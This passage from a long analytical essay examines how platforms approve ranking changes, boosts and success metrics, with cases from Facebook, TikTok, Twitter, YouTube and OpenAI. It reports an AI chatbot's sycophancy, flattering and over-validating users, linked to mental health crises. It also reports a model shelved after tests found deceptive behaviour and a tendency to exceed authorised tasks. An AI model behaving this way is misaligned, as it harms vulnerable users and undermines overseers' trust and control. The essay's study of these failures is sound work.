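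These accounts can all be roughly true, since "at some point" covers both November and February. The more serious problem is that Facebook used reports of individual posts to decide when the emergency was over, and those reports were a poor proxy for harm across the broader network. NPR (2021) reports that a dangerous movement was gathering momentum on the platform and that this became clear to Facebook only after the attack on the Capitol. In its own analysis, quoted by Fortune (2021), the company concluded that an early focus on individual violations "made us miss the harm in the broader network."

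On 6 January 2021, rioters broke through the last police barricades shortly after 2 p.m. Reports of incitement to violence ran at about seven times the previous week's hourly rate. Facebook managers approved further measures at emergency meetings later that day, after the violence had begun. These included demoting some posts and stopping certain videos from spreading rapidly, and they took effect quickly once approved.

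The restriction on new groups is still in force as far as the public knows. Facebook withdrew some other changes to groups after an internal study found that they reduced group growth too much for the harm they prevented, in effect returning to its ordinary launch criteria.

A protective measure would be safer with a review date than with an expiry date. Expiry dates are a common safeguard for emergency powers, but here one could have made things worse by letting protections lapse without review. With a review date, the measure would stay in force until a named person gave a written reason for ending it, and that reason would have to cover more than the signal that had triggered the measure. This might not have changed the outcome in 2020. A former employee quoted in *Inside Facebook, Jan. 6 violence fueled anger, regret over missed warning signs* recalled feeling that staff "could take a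 victory lap", and people in that mood might have signed off on ending the measures. But a later reviewer would at least have known who ended each measure, when and why.

### Heating at TikTok

In January 2023 Forbes reported that staff at TikTok and its parent company ByteDance hand-picked videos and pushed them into the "For You" feed until they reached a set number of views, a practice employees called "heating". The report drew on internal documents and accounts from six current and former employees. The companies had never disclosed the practice. TikTok confirmed that some American staff could heat videos and said the purpose was to "introduce celebrities and emerging creators", according to PetaPixel's *TikTok Admits Its Own Employees Can Decide What Videos Go Viral* (2023).

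The Media Leader's *TikTok accused of undisclosed post-boosting* says that TikTok also used heating to attract brands and creators. *TikTok Apparently Has A Secret ‘Heating’ Button To Make Any Video Viral* (Leow, 2023) says that some employees used it for personal interests.

According to techyes' *Tiktok heating view boosts creators businesses*, the internal document put heated videos at 1–2% of daily views, while TikTok's spokesperson said that they made up 0.002% of videos in "For You" feeds. Both figures can be right if the second counts separate videos. In that case, a heated video received 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average one, and TikTok's figure measures how rarely staff heated videos but not how much heating increased their views.

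According to the document, heating could also have "a significant impact on overall core metrics". Views of a heated video partly reflect an employee's choice, so an analyst who counts them all as demand will overestimate how much people wanted to watch it. A model trained on those views may keep recommending similar videos after the boost ends.

TikTok's case therefore suggests that employees should have to give a reason for each boost, and that the company should log it. The reason has to be specific enough to check, such as "new creator, first 30 days", because almost any video would serve the other purpose TikTok gave, to "diversify the content experience". The log would record the employee, the account, the reason and the views delivered. Auditors could then look for staff who repeatedly boost the same accounts, and analysts could remove the extra views from their data. Boosts should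 end automatically, since one that lapses by accident does little harm.

### The boost to Elon Musk's posts

In February 2023, a post about the Super Bowl by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner and chief executive, received about 9.1 million impressions, while President Biden's received nearly 29 million. According to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, Musk flew back to the Bay Area that night to demand answers, and about 80 people worked on the problem. His deputies had told the engineers that they would all lose their jobs if they didn't fix it.

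By Monday afternoon Twitter had deployed code that multiplied the score of Musk's posts by 1,000. The code also let his posts bypass quality filters and the rule that stops one account from flooding the feed. Twitter lowered the factor after complaints but kept a boost.

Musk called the report "bogus" and said Twitter would sue the "disgruntled employee" behind it (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a ‘disgruntled employee’*). Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy* quotes him as saying that six months of data on his likes and views disproved it, although he acknowledged a brief bug. Nickels (2023), in *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach*, reports that data a Queensland University of Technology researcher collected from Twitter appears to support the claim of a boost. The boost is fairly well supported,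 but the exact factor depends on Platformer's sources and documents.

There may have been a real fault to fix, since some engineers estimated that Musk's posts were appearing only about half as often as they should have. Fixing that for every account with the same problem would have been ordinary maintenance. If someone had written down the reason for the override, it would have been clear that a shortfall of about half did not justify boosting his posts by a factor of 1,000.

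The usual safeguard against abuse by one person is a second approver, but that approver has to be someone the requester can't dismiss, such as an independent director or an outside auditor. Approval from any of those 80 people would have meant little. At a company with a controlling owner, publishing the code may be the only effective check, and it works only if the published code is the code that runs.

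Waiting for a second approval delays the response to an emergency. A company could let one manager on duty demote content or suspend a feature alone, as long as a second person confirms the decision within a day. Boosting a particular account is seldom urgent, so the company can require the second approval beforehand.

### Agents that tune the recommender

Engineers at several large platforms have described language-model agents that propose, code and test changes to recommenders. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers YouTube, and *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers Google Discover, a feed of articles and videos. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) covers a gaming-community app run by NetEase, and *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) covers search suggestions at Meta. Kuaishou's AgentX, discussed earlier, is another example.

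| Platform | What agents do | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Rewrite models and reward functions; start and stop live tests | The initial idea; the final review of the metrics |
| Google Discover | Choose weights and prepare live tests | Whether each test starts |
| Kuaishou | Propose, code and test changes | Which ideas go ahead; moderate guardrail breaches |
| NetEase | Propose changes and test them offline | Which changes get a live test; the launch |
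| Meta | Propose changes and test them offline | The objective and direction; the live test; the launch |

YouTube's agents have the most freedom because they can change the reward function, which defines what the ranking model learns to maximise. In doing so, they choose a proxy for users' satisfaction. One agent searched the viewing logs and added a signal for whether people were actively engaging with the site. In a live test, the new reward raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05%. The agent screened candidate rewards by how well the resulting predictions matched behaviour such as long watches, and the live tests used business metrics. As with Netflix's decision rules, gains on those metrics don't show that people were more satisfied.

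The published instructions for YouTube's live-testing agent state guardrails in text, such as a 1% limit on one metric's rise. NetEase instead enforces its offline guardrails with fixed code, which rejects any breach regardless of the justification the agent generates. This is safer because a language model can misinterpret an instruction.

Meta's experience shows why people still need to examine an agent's objective. The first version of its agents optimised a measure of click prediction that gave too much credit for cases where the user was obviously heading for a particular page. Engineers noticed that the offline gains didn't carry over to real users and replaced the measure. The final model raised search volume by 0.23% but made the page slower to appear, and Meta launched it anyway. Li and colleagues point out that an agent pursuing quality alone would not have flagged this trade-off.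 The human choice of metric also deserves some doubt, because Kohavi and Longbotham warned that people may search more when results get worse, and Meta's measures of what users did after searching were only "directionally positive".

### Can reviewers keep up?

Wang and colleagues report on the order of 100 experiments a week with agents, compared with 1 to 10 with the human workflow. They count zero engineering hours per experiment, which evidently leaves out the final review. If a careful review took half an hour, 100 experiments a week would need 50 hours of review. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) reports 262 completed proposals in ten days at Kuaishou, which is a similar volume.

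Researchers who ran large groups of agents on other scientific work concluded that they "could not review as fast as the agents produced" (*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 2026). They expected that a system that depends on human sign-off would record many reviews that nobody had really done. They left open whether agents could review as well as people.

Kuaishou's approval stage passed only 28% of 374 ideas, but this low rate is little evidence that anyone closely examined the effects on users. *AgentX* reports that 64.7% of the 268 rejections were for conflicts over a parameter that another experiment was using. Only 1.2%, about three ideas, were rejected mainly for a weak hypothesis or a risk to a guardrail, though the true number may be higher because an idea with several faults was counted only under whichever came first on the list of reasons. *AgentX* also counts human intervention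 during coding as a defect, worth 18% of its code-quality score. That makes sense as a measure of automation, but it could discourage engineers from stepping in.

Reviewers also depend on the agents' earlier filtering. At NetEase, a change that passes the offline test becomes the baseline for the next one, so a lucky result can stay in the system and distort later comparisons. Zhang and colleagues call this the "KEEP ratchet" and concede that the check for random variation was switched off in the setup they audited. At Kuaishou, the AUC of repeated runs of the same model had a standard deviation of 0.0010 to 0.0022. Even at the lower figure, a useless change would seem to beat its baseline by at least 0.001 about one time in four.

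Meta reduced the reviewers' work by bundling changes. Its agents tried 1,097 changes and accepted 325, and engineers then reviewed a single model that combined the accepted changes and ran one live test. This keeps the review manageable, but the test can't show which change slowed the page. Who does the review may matter too. *RecSys Factory* (2026) reports its developers' impression that campaign managers treated an agent's suggestion as authoritative, while engineers treated it as a hypothesis to edit. That impression is weak evidence because it comes only from 16 trial runs and from conversations.

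The timing of the review is at least as important as its speed. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes live tests of agents' strategies that each used 10% of real traffic. On a service with 100 million users, that could be 10 million people affected before any launch review. Approval before the live test, as at Google Discover and NetEase, protects those people. A company whose reviewers fall behind could let software reject any number of proposals, but cap live tests at the number its reviewers have time to read.

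## Do people decide better than the metric?

Letting people overrule a metric helps users only if those people make better decisions than following the metric would. Psychologists have studied a version of this question since the 1950s, mostly by comparing experts' judgments with simple formulas, and the formulas have usually been more accurate.

### Meehl and the broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared experts, who could weigh everything known about a case, with fixed formulas that combined a few recorded facts. Both were used to predict, for example, whether a psychiatric patient would recover or a parolee would reoffend. In about 20 studies that tried both, the formulas almost always did at least as well as the experts. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000)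 found much the same across 136 studies. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They clearly beat the experts in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clearly lost in 6–16%.

Consistency probably explains part of the gap, since a formula always gives the same answer to the same case and a tired expert may not. Experts also tend to give vivid details too much weight, and many never find out which of their predictions were wrong.

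Meehl allowed an exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but this one is easy to verify and decisive. Experts' reasons for overruling a formula are seldom so clear. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that experts who are free to overrule a formula do so too often, and are wrong more often than right when they do.

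### What happens when people overrule a score

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work but let managers overrule its recommendations. An earlier version of the paper, covering 131 locations that adopted the test at different times, reports that the test increased how long new workers stayed in the job by about 15%. Among managers with similar applicants, those who overruled the test more often ended up with worse hires. The study didn't randomly assign managers to make exceptions, so some of the difference may come from the workplaces. But if managers had made most exceptions because of good private information, those who made many should have done better.

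Child protection workers did better in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some of its inputs, so some of the scores it showed workers were wrong. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

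The workers hadn't been told which scores were wrong, but they could still see the family's correct history in the data system. This is close to Meehl's broken-leg example, because they had a decisive fact that the score lacked. The hiring managers were overruling a test that worked, and their extra information was mostly an impression from an interview.

Some people are also much better than others at overruling an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, and they seemed to use more relevant private information and react less to dramatic recent events.

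Evidence from business forecasting is more favourable to human judgment. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies whose planners could adjust a computer's figures. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help, perhaps because planners made them when they had specific information, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales.

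*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. A company therefore can't assume that adding a human reviewer to an accurate system will make it more accurate.

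### Editors against an algorithm

The experiment closest to recommenders took place in online news. In *The Editor and the Algorithm*, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) worked with a German news site that showed some readers articles chosen by an editor and others articles chosen by a personalising algorithm. The algorithm won more clicks on average. The editor did relatively better when the site knew little about a reader, and an earlier version of the study found the same during breaking news. An editor can recognise the importance of a breaking story before it has much click history. Peukert, Sen and Claussen estimated that assigning each reader to whichever did better could raise clicks by up to 13%.

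This is good evidence that people can have knowledge that a recommender lacks. But the experiment scored both sides by clicks, so it can't show which left readers better informed or more satisfied. An editor who gave up clicks to put an important story at the top would have scored lower.

### Surrogation

Reviewers can also lose sight of the goal through surrogation, the habit of treating a measure as if it were the thing it stands for. A product manager does this when they say that a change "made the feed more meaningful" because the MSI metric rose. Unlike someone deliberately gaming the metric, the manager sincerely believes that the number and the goal are the same. A reviewer with this habit will agree with the metric almost every time, which removes much of the point of human review.

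Choi, Hecht and Tayler tested remedies for surrogation, which is treating a measure as if it were the strategy it represents, in experiments with participants acting as managers. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), participants whose pay depended on one measure of a strategy surrogated more than those whose pay depended on several. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), people who had helped choose the strategy surrogated less, but discussing it without a say in the choice was not enough to reduce surrogation. Someone who chose "close friendships" over "entertainment" as a recommender's goal, for example, had to think about what a friendship is, and may notice more easily when a count of comments fails to capture it.

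Companies could give ranking engineers and launch reviewers a real say in setting goals, but judging from Facebook's example, I would not expect too much from it.

Zuckerberg personally chose the goal behind MSI. But two years later, according to Stepanov's memo, a material loss of MSI was still a reason to refuse a fix. The experiments were also short, and nobody knows how long the benefit lasts for people who see the same dashboard at work every morning.

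### Can oversight make things worse?

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that human review can do harm even when the reviewers mean well. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Green argues on empirical grounds that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, because they defer to bad recommendations and overrule good ones. If the review doesn't work, promising it makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency and its supplier blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on it, and then to seek public approval.

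One reply is that accuracy is not the only reason to involve people. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list other roles, such as explaining a decision, taking responsibility for it or slowing a process down. They agree that lawmakers often add a human carelessly, and want the law to specify the human's role. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that oversight can work if the overseer has enough power over the system, enough access to the facts, self-control and suitable intentions. The workers in the Allegheny study did catch errors, which also counts against the strongest reading of Green's first claim.

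Green's second claim seems to me the harder one to answer, and it applies to companies as well as governments.

A platform can cite its launch review as proof that it takes care without publishing how often the review blocks a launch. It could test its reviewers by including old changes that looked good at launch but that it later reversed. If reviewers who don't recognise these changes approve nine out of ten of them, the review offers users little protection.

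### OpenAI's sycophantic update

ChatGPT is a chatbot, but in April 2025 its maker, OpenAI, faced the same kind of conflict as Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI gave its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives more detail in a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

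OpenAI trains its chat models partly by rating their answers with several reward signals and making highly rated answers more likely. The weights on these signals work much like the weights in a feed's value model. For an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and the other changes in the update had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

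Engineers built many versions and tested the best few on a small share of users. One version, which staff called HH, stood out in these A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update.

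The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH a "vibe check". One member said HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI describes a weaker warning. It says some expert testers felt the behaviour was "slightly off" and some were more concerned about tone and style, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

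OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. It therefore had to choose between good numbers and what it calls "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the model because users had liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". Neither account names the person who decided. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists who authorised the release as an open question.

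The reversal was fast:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete, and users soon complain of absurd flattery |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions late at night to reduce the problem |
| Monday 28 April | A full rollback begins and takes about 24 hours |

The rollback only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT returned to a version from late March, which was also among those that chief executive Sam Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was live for only a few days, so that launch can't account for most of the harm in these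 cases.

A satisfaction survey would probably not have revealed the problem with HH to OpenAI. In most of the conflicts described earlier, users' behaviour conflicted with their stated opinions. Here, users preferred HH and came back to it more, and the evidence against it came from people who had read its answers closely with a written standard in mind.

### Should the testers have had a veto?

The testers were right about HH, but that is why the case became famous. OpenAI hasn't said how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. Without that number, nobody can say how reliable their warnings are.

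Even an unreliable warning can justify stopping a launch, though. Let h be the chance that an update is harmful given that testers object, B the harm avoided by blocking a bad update, and C the benefit lost by blocking a good one. Blocking is the better choice if

h > C / (B + C)

Suppose five of 100 updates are harmful, and testers object to four of those five and to 19 of the 95 good ones. An objection is right only 4 times in 23, or about 17% of the time. If launching a harmful update does nine times as much damage as blocking a good one, the company should block any update with more than a 10% chance of being harmful, so it should block the ones testers object to. If launching a harmful update does only three times as much damage, the threshold rises to 25%, and the company should launch them. Studies in Meehl's tradition mostly count how often each side is right, which is a poor guide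 when one kind of error does much more damage than the other.

OpenAI also had a less drastic option than launching or abandoning the update. It could have held HH back for a week or two, asked the testers exactly what bothered them, and measured how often it happened before deciding.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done since

In May 2025 the company promised to:

- approve model behaviour explicitly for every launch, and block a launch over problems such as deception or personality on the strength of qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good
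- give spot checks and hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- add an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases, so that interested users could comment before launch
- improve its offline tests and A/B tests, and include sycophancy in the launch process
- measure better how well models follow its published rules for their behaviour
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

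The promises about measurement have the best public record. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users.

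But a new test mostly protects against the kind of failure that prompted it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for conversations with signs of delusion or mania. Neither test existed when the August model launched. When OpenAI later ran them on that model, only 50.7% of its answers were acceptable on emotional reliance and 27.3% on delusion or mania. An October update scored 97.6% and 92.6%. OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the August scores don't show how often ChatGPT failed in normal use, and they probably make the improvement look larger than it was.

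The pressure to raise the metric also continued. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. Users added to this pressure. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, restored it for paying subscribers after a backlash, and retired it in February 2026. One user credited the model with talking him out of suicide, while plaintiffs in 13 lawsuits blamed ChatGPT for suicides, breakdowns and other harm.

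There is some evidence that a model's behaviour can now stop its launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that can block a model even from internal use. Later in September 2026, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor and a tendency to go beyond authorised tasks. This fits the promise to treat deception as a reason to block. However, Astra failed tests, which makes it an easier case than HH. It is still unknown what OpenAI would do if every number looked good and only the testers objected.

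Outsiders have had little chance to check the rest. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that in June 2026, attorneys general from 42 states demanded records on sycophancy and user retention. Those records could show who approved HH and what the testers had told them.

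### When an override is likely to help

An override is most likely to help when the person knows something relevant that the metric leaves out. A launch reviewer who has spent an hour reading the posts that a new ranking promotes, or the complaints about it, may have this advantage, but one who sees only the dashboard does not. The advantage is often temporary, because a company can start measuring a problem once it is known, as OpenAI did with sycophancy. Language models can also process far more text than Meehl's formulas could, so there are probably fewer facts that only people can take into account. Reviewers' time is therefore best spent looking for problems that nobody measures yet.

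Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, conclude that a person's intuition is trustworthy only if the environment is regular enough to learn from and the person has had the chance to learn. Launch reviewers rarely get that chance, because a change they stop never reaches users. Retests and holdouts can supply some of the missing evidence, but slowly. It takes about 190 decisions with known outcomes to distinguish a group of reviewers who are right 60% of the time from one that is guessing. Airbnb's system flags 25 experiments a month, and reviewers stop about five of them. Collecting 190 outcomes would take more than three years if the company followed up only the stopped experiments, and about eight months if it followed up all the flagged ones.

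Reviewers should also have no stake in the metric. A manager who must explain a fall in daily users has a reason to doubt the testers. Georgetown Law's *Reducing AI Sycophancy Risk* (2025) summarises a proposal to separate revenue decisions from safety oversight, which would help. But a team that exists to find harm can be biased the other way and may object too often. The Model Behavior team's warning deserved extra weight partly because the team had spent years making ChatGPT warmer, so it had no obvious reason to dislike a friendly model.

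Findings from hiring, bail and sales forecasting apply only partly to recommenders. In those studies, researchers could score people and formulas against the same outcome, such as how long a worker stayed. The findings give a company good reason to distrust a manager who overrules a well-tested retention forecast on a hunch. They are much less useful for deciding whether retention is the right goal, because a more accurate forecast of retention can't settle that question.

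The OpenAI case is closer, but people may take longer to notice a problem in a feed. Flattery is visible in a single answer, so testers noticed it before launch and users within hours. A feed that slowly makes teenagers unhappier may contain no single post that looks wrong, so a reviewer could read it for hours without noticing a problem.

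## What should the approval of a new success metric require?

For harms that build up slowly, the choice of success metric probably matters more than any single launch review. YouTube has changed its main metric more than once, and people involved have described the first change in unusual detail.

### From views to watch time

When the engineer Cristos Goodrow took over search and recommendations at YouTube in early 2011, the team's priority was video views. He described the problem in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The user would then try another video, and another, and YouTube counted a view for each disappointing video.

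In September 2011 Goodrow sent YouTube's leaders an email headed "Watch time, and only watch time". In *Stretch*, a chapter of John Doerr's *Measure What Matters* (2017), Wojcicki and Goodrow recall strong resistance. Many at Google thought the idea close to heresy, because the company's search engine existed to send people elsewhere as fast as possible. The change would also reduce views, which creators cared about, and revenue, because YouTube showed ads only before a video started.

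Goodrow asked colleagues to imagine a user who wants to learn to tie a bow tie. One video teaches this in a minute. Another lasts ten minutes and is very funny, but the viewer may still not be able to tie the tie. The search staff wanted to rank the short video first, and Goodrow wanted the long one. He argued that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video.

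Goodrow won the argument after six months but doesn't name the person who approved the change. Shishir Mehrotra, who ran product and engineering, recalls in *Rituals for hypergrowth* that he, the business head Robert Kyncl and the chief executive Salar Kamangar mainly ran YouTube at the time. A small fixed group attended decision meetings, and staff sent round a paper with the options beforehand. One or more of the three executives probably approved watch time this way, but neither account confirms it.

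YouTube made the switch on 15 March 2012, and daily views immediately fell by about 20%. Some creators lost advertising income, and one told Goodrow that he would have to go back to work. Goodrow alternated between pride and panic until he saw in the data that as many people were visiting as before and that watch time was rising.

That autumn Kamangar and his lieutenants set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, roughly ten times the level at the time. They told employees it would matter more than revenue, according to The Information. Goodrow's name later appeared beside the target at every weekly staff meeting, and he had promised to resign if YouTube missed it. In 2016 alone, engineers found around 150 improvements. Some added only 0.2% to watch time, but 150 gains of that size would compound to about 35%.

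By then YouTube had begun to look beyond watch time, and in 2015 it started to include users' satisfaction in its recommendations. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) quotes a 2019 document in which Google explained that people may watch for longer without having a positive experience. The search staff had already made much the same point about the bow tie.

YouTube now describes a measure called valued watch time, which counts only videos that users rate four or five stars out of five in surveys. A model predicts the ratings of people who don't answer, and staff check it against real answers held out of its training data. YouTube published the fall in views from 2012, but Stray found no figure for how much the surveys had raised satisfaction.

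YouTube introduced a later metric in an even less orderly way. *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that the company was using "quality watch time" to help run search results, advertisements and payments to creators before it had settled how the metric worked. The article's sources were anonymous, and YouTube declined to comment on the metric.

YouTube had good reasons to stop measuring success by views in 2012, but much weaker reasons to equate watch time with viewers' happiness. Goodrow's argument linked the two by definition, so there was nothing to test. Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in 2014, kept the billion-hour goal even though she called it "a religion" and feared that it could do damage if managed badly. Bloomberg later concluded that a preoccupation with engagement had left YouTube's executives unable or unwilling to respond to internal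 warnings about extreme and misleading videos.

### Two published templates

Stray drew on the Facebook and YouTube cases to propose a process for adding well-being metrics to commercial systems. A company first identifies the community it wants to help, such as the residents of one city or people of a certain age. It then chooses a well-being metric, and Stray thinks the community's involvement may matter most at this stage. The company judges the product team by the metric, and either writes it into the ranking code or uses it to assess other design changes. Afterwards it checks what happened to people and adjusts the metric if necessary. Throughout, it publishes enough for outsiders to take part.

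Facebook (with MSI) and YouTube seem to have followed only the middle of this process. Stray found no record that either company had consulted the users it meant to help, and no public evaluation of the results. The companies may have done both privately. Stray worked for Partnership on AI, which receives money from Facebook and Google, although neither company funded the article.

One weakness of the process is that the team starts optimising for the metric before anyone has checked its effect on people. *Position* (2026), a proposal about language models, suggests a safer order. Developers would ask users follow-up questions days or weeks later, use the answers only for evaluation at first, and train models on them once the measure had proved valid. The drawback is that the system keeps optimising the old metric during this delay.

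*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a document that developers would update for as long as a system runs. Its most useful feature here is that it separates performance metrics, which the system optimises or its designers use to tune it, from oversight metrics, which people only monitor. Developers would have to explain why each oversight metric needs monitoring and why they left it out of the objective.

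A Reward Report also lists known ways in which similar systems have gone wrong, sets a timetable for revisions and names events that would trigger an earlier one, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold or an affected group using a right to demand an audit. A changelog records what the developers changed and why. Gilbert and colleagues wrote sample reports for several systems, including Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 and the film recommender MovieLens, but not for the feed of a large platform. Their template is good for recording choices, but it doesn't set a standard of evidence that a new metric must meet.

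### The approval file

Suppose a video service wants to replace minutes watched with "valued minutes", a measure like YouTube's. The table shows what its approval file could contain. "Documented practice" means at least one company has done something similar, not that most do. "Published proposal" means researchers have recommended the item. "Inference" means the item follows from the cases and evidence, but they include no published model for it.

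| Item | Entry for valued minutes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the metric stands for | Time that people are still glad about the next day | Published proposal |
| Evidence that moving one moves the other | Past A/B tests that measured both valued minutes and next-day regret | Documented practice for retention; inference for regret |
| Results by user group | Teenagers, the heaviest users, and subscribers compared with non-subscribers | Published proposal |
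| Ways to game it | Fan and protest voting; moving the survey to a better moment | Published proposal |
| Weights and guardrails | A limit on minutes that users don't value; the expected loss of total minutes | Documented practice |
| Team goals and pay | A team goal only after the first holdout result; no bonus in the first year | Goals and pay links are documented practice; the delay is inference |
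| Recorded dissent | Each objection, with a result that would support it | Inference |
| Review date | Twelve months after adoption | Published proposal |
| Conditions for withdrawal | Regret rises in a holdout while valued minutes also rise | Inference |

Naming the outcome precisely can expose a fault in the metric before anyone collects data. Suppose people watch 40 minutes a day and value 75% of it, which gives 30 valued minutes and 10 unvalued ones. A new ranking raises viewing to 50 minutes, but people value only 64% of it. Valued minutes rise to 32, a gain of about 7%, while unvalued minutes rise from 10 to 18. If the company wants people to waste less time, it needs either a different metric or a guardrail on unvalued minutes.

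YouTube's check against held-back answers shows whether its model can predict a star rating, but not whether someone who gives a video five stars tonight will be glad tomorrow that they watched it. The company would have to ask some of the same people the next day. For the reasons given earlier about surrogates, it would then need randomised tests to show that changes which raise valued minutes also reduce regret.

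Approval should require separate results for a channel's fans and for other viewers, as well as results by age and country. The people who rate a video are mostly people who chose to watch it. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told Bergen and Shaw that the five latest videos from a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes. YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so it lets judgments about responsibility overrule satisfaction.

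Creators began trying to game YouTube's metrics soon after the 2012 change. In a post that year, YouTube said that some were making videos shorter to raise the share that people finished, while others were making them longer to add watch time. It warned that both tactics were unlikely to work. Viewers can distort a metric too. In December 2018, large numbers of them disliked YouTube's own review of the year to protest against its policies. Before approval, the company could ask a few engineers and creators to look for ways to raise valued minutes without improving anything. They might find, for instance, that ratings rise if the survey appears only after music videos.

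The entry on weights should include the expected loss in the old metric. Goodrow's colleagues knew beforehand that views would fall. Later, when a change threatened the billion-hour target, staff estimated the loss and built agreement before going ahead. A written estimate would also protect managers from blame when the old metric falls, protection that Instagram's managers apparently lacked over the break reminder.

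Whether to tie pay to a new metric is harder to settle. Bergen and Shaw report that YouTube uses its main metrics to decide how to pay staff, and Stray wants companies to judge teams by well-being metrics so that teams have a reason to change more than the ranking. Teams can ignore a metric that has no consequences for them, but a bonus tied to the metric also gives them a reason to exploit its faults before anyone else has found them. A new bonus may not offset older incentives either. In February 2026 a plaintiffs' lawyer told jurors that Goodrow's pay rose with the company's share price, according to The Straits Times' *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction*. Goodrow replied that YouTube aims to give people value and isn't designed to maximise time.

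An objection to a new metric is most useful when it is written as a testable prediction. The public knows about the search staff's objection mainly because Goodrow, who defeated it, told the story years later. If the staff had predicted in writing that viewers would rate the long bow-tie video lower, YouTube could have tested this with a small survey in 2012. The survey might have shown that the staff were wrong, which would also have been useful to know.

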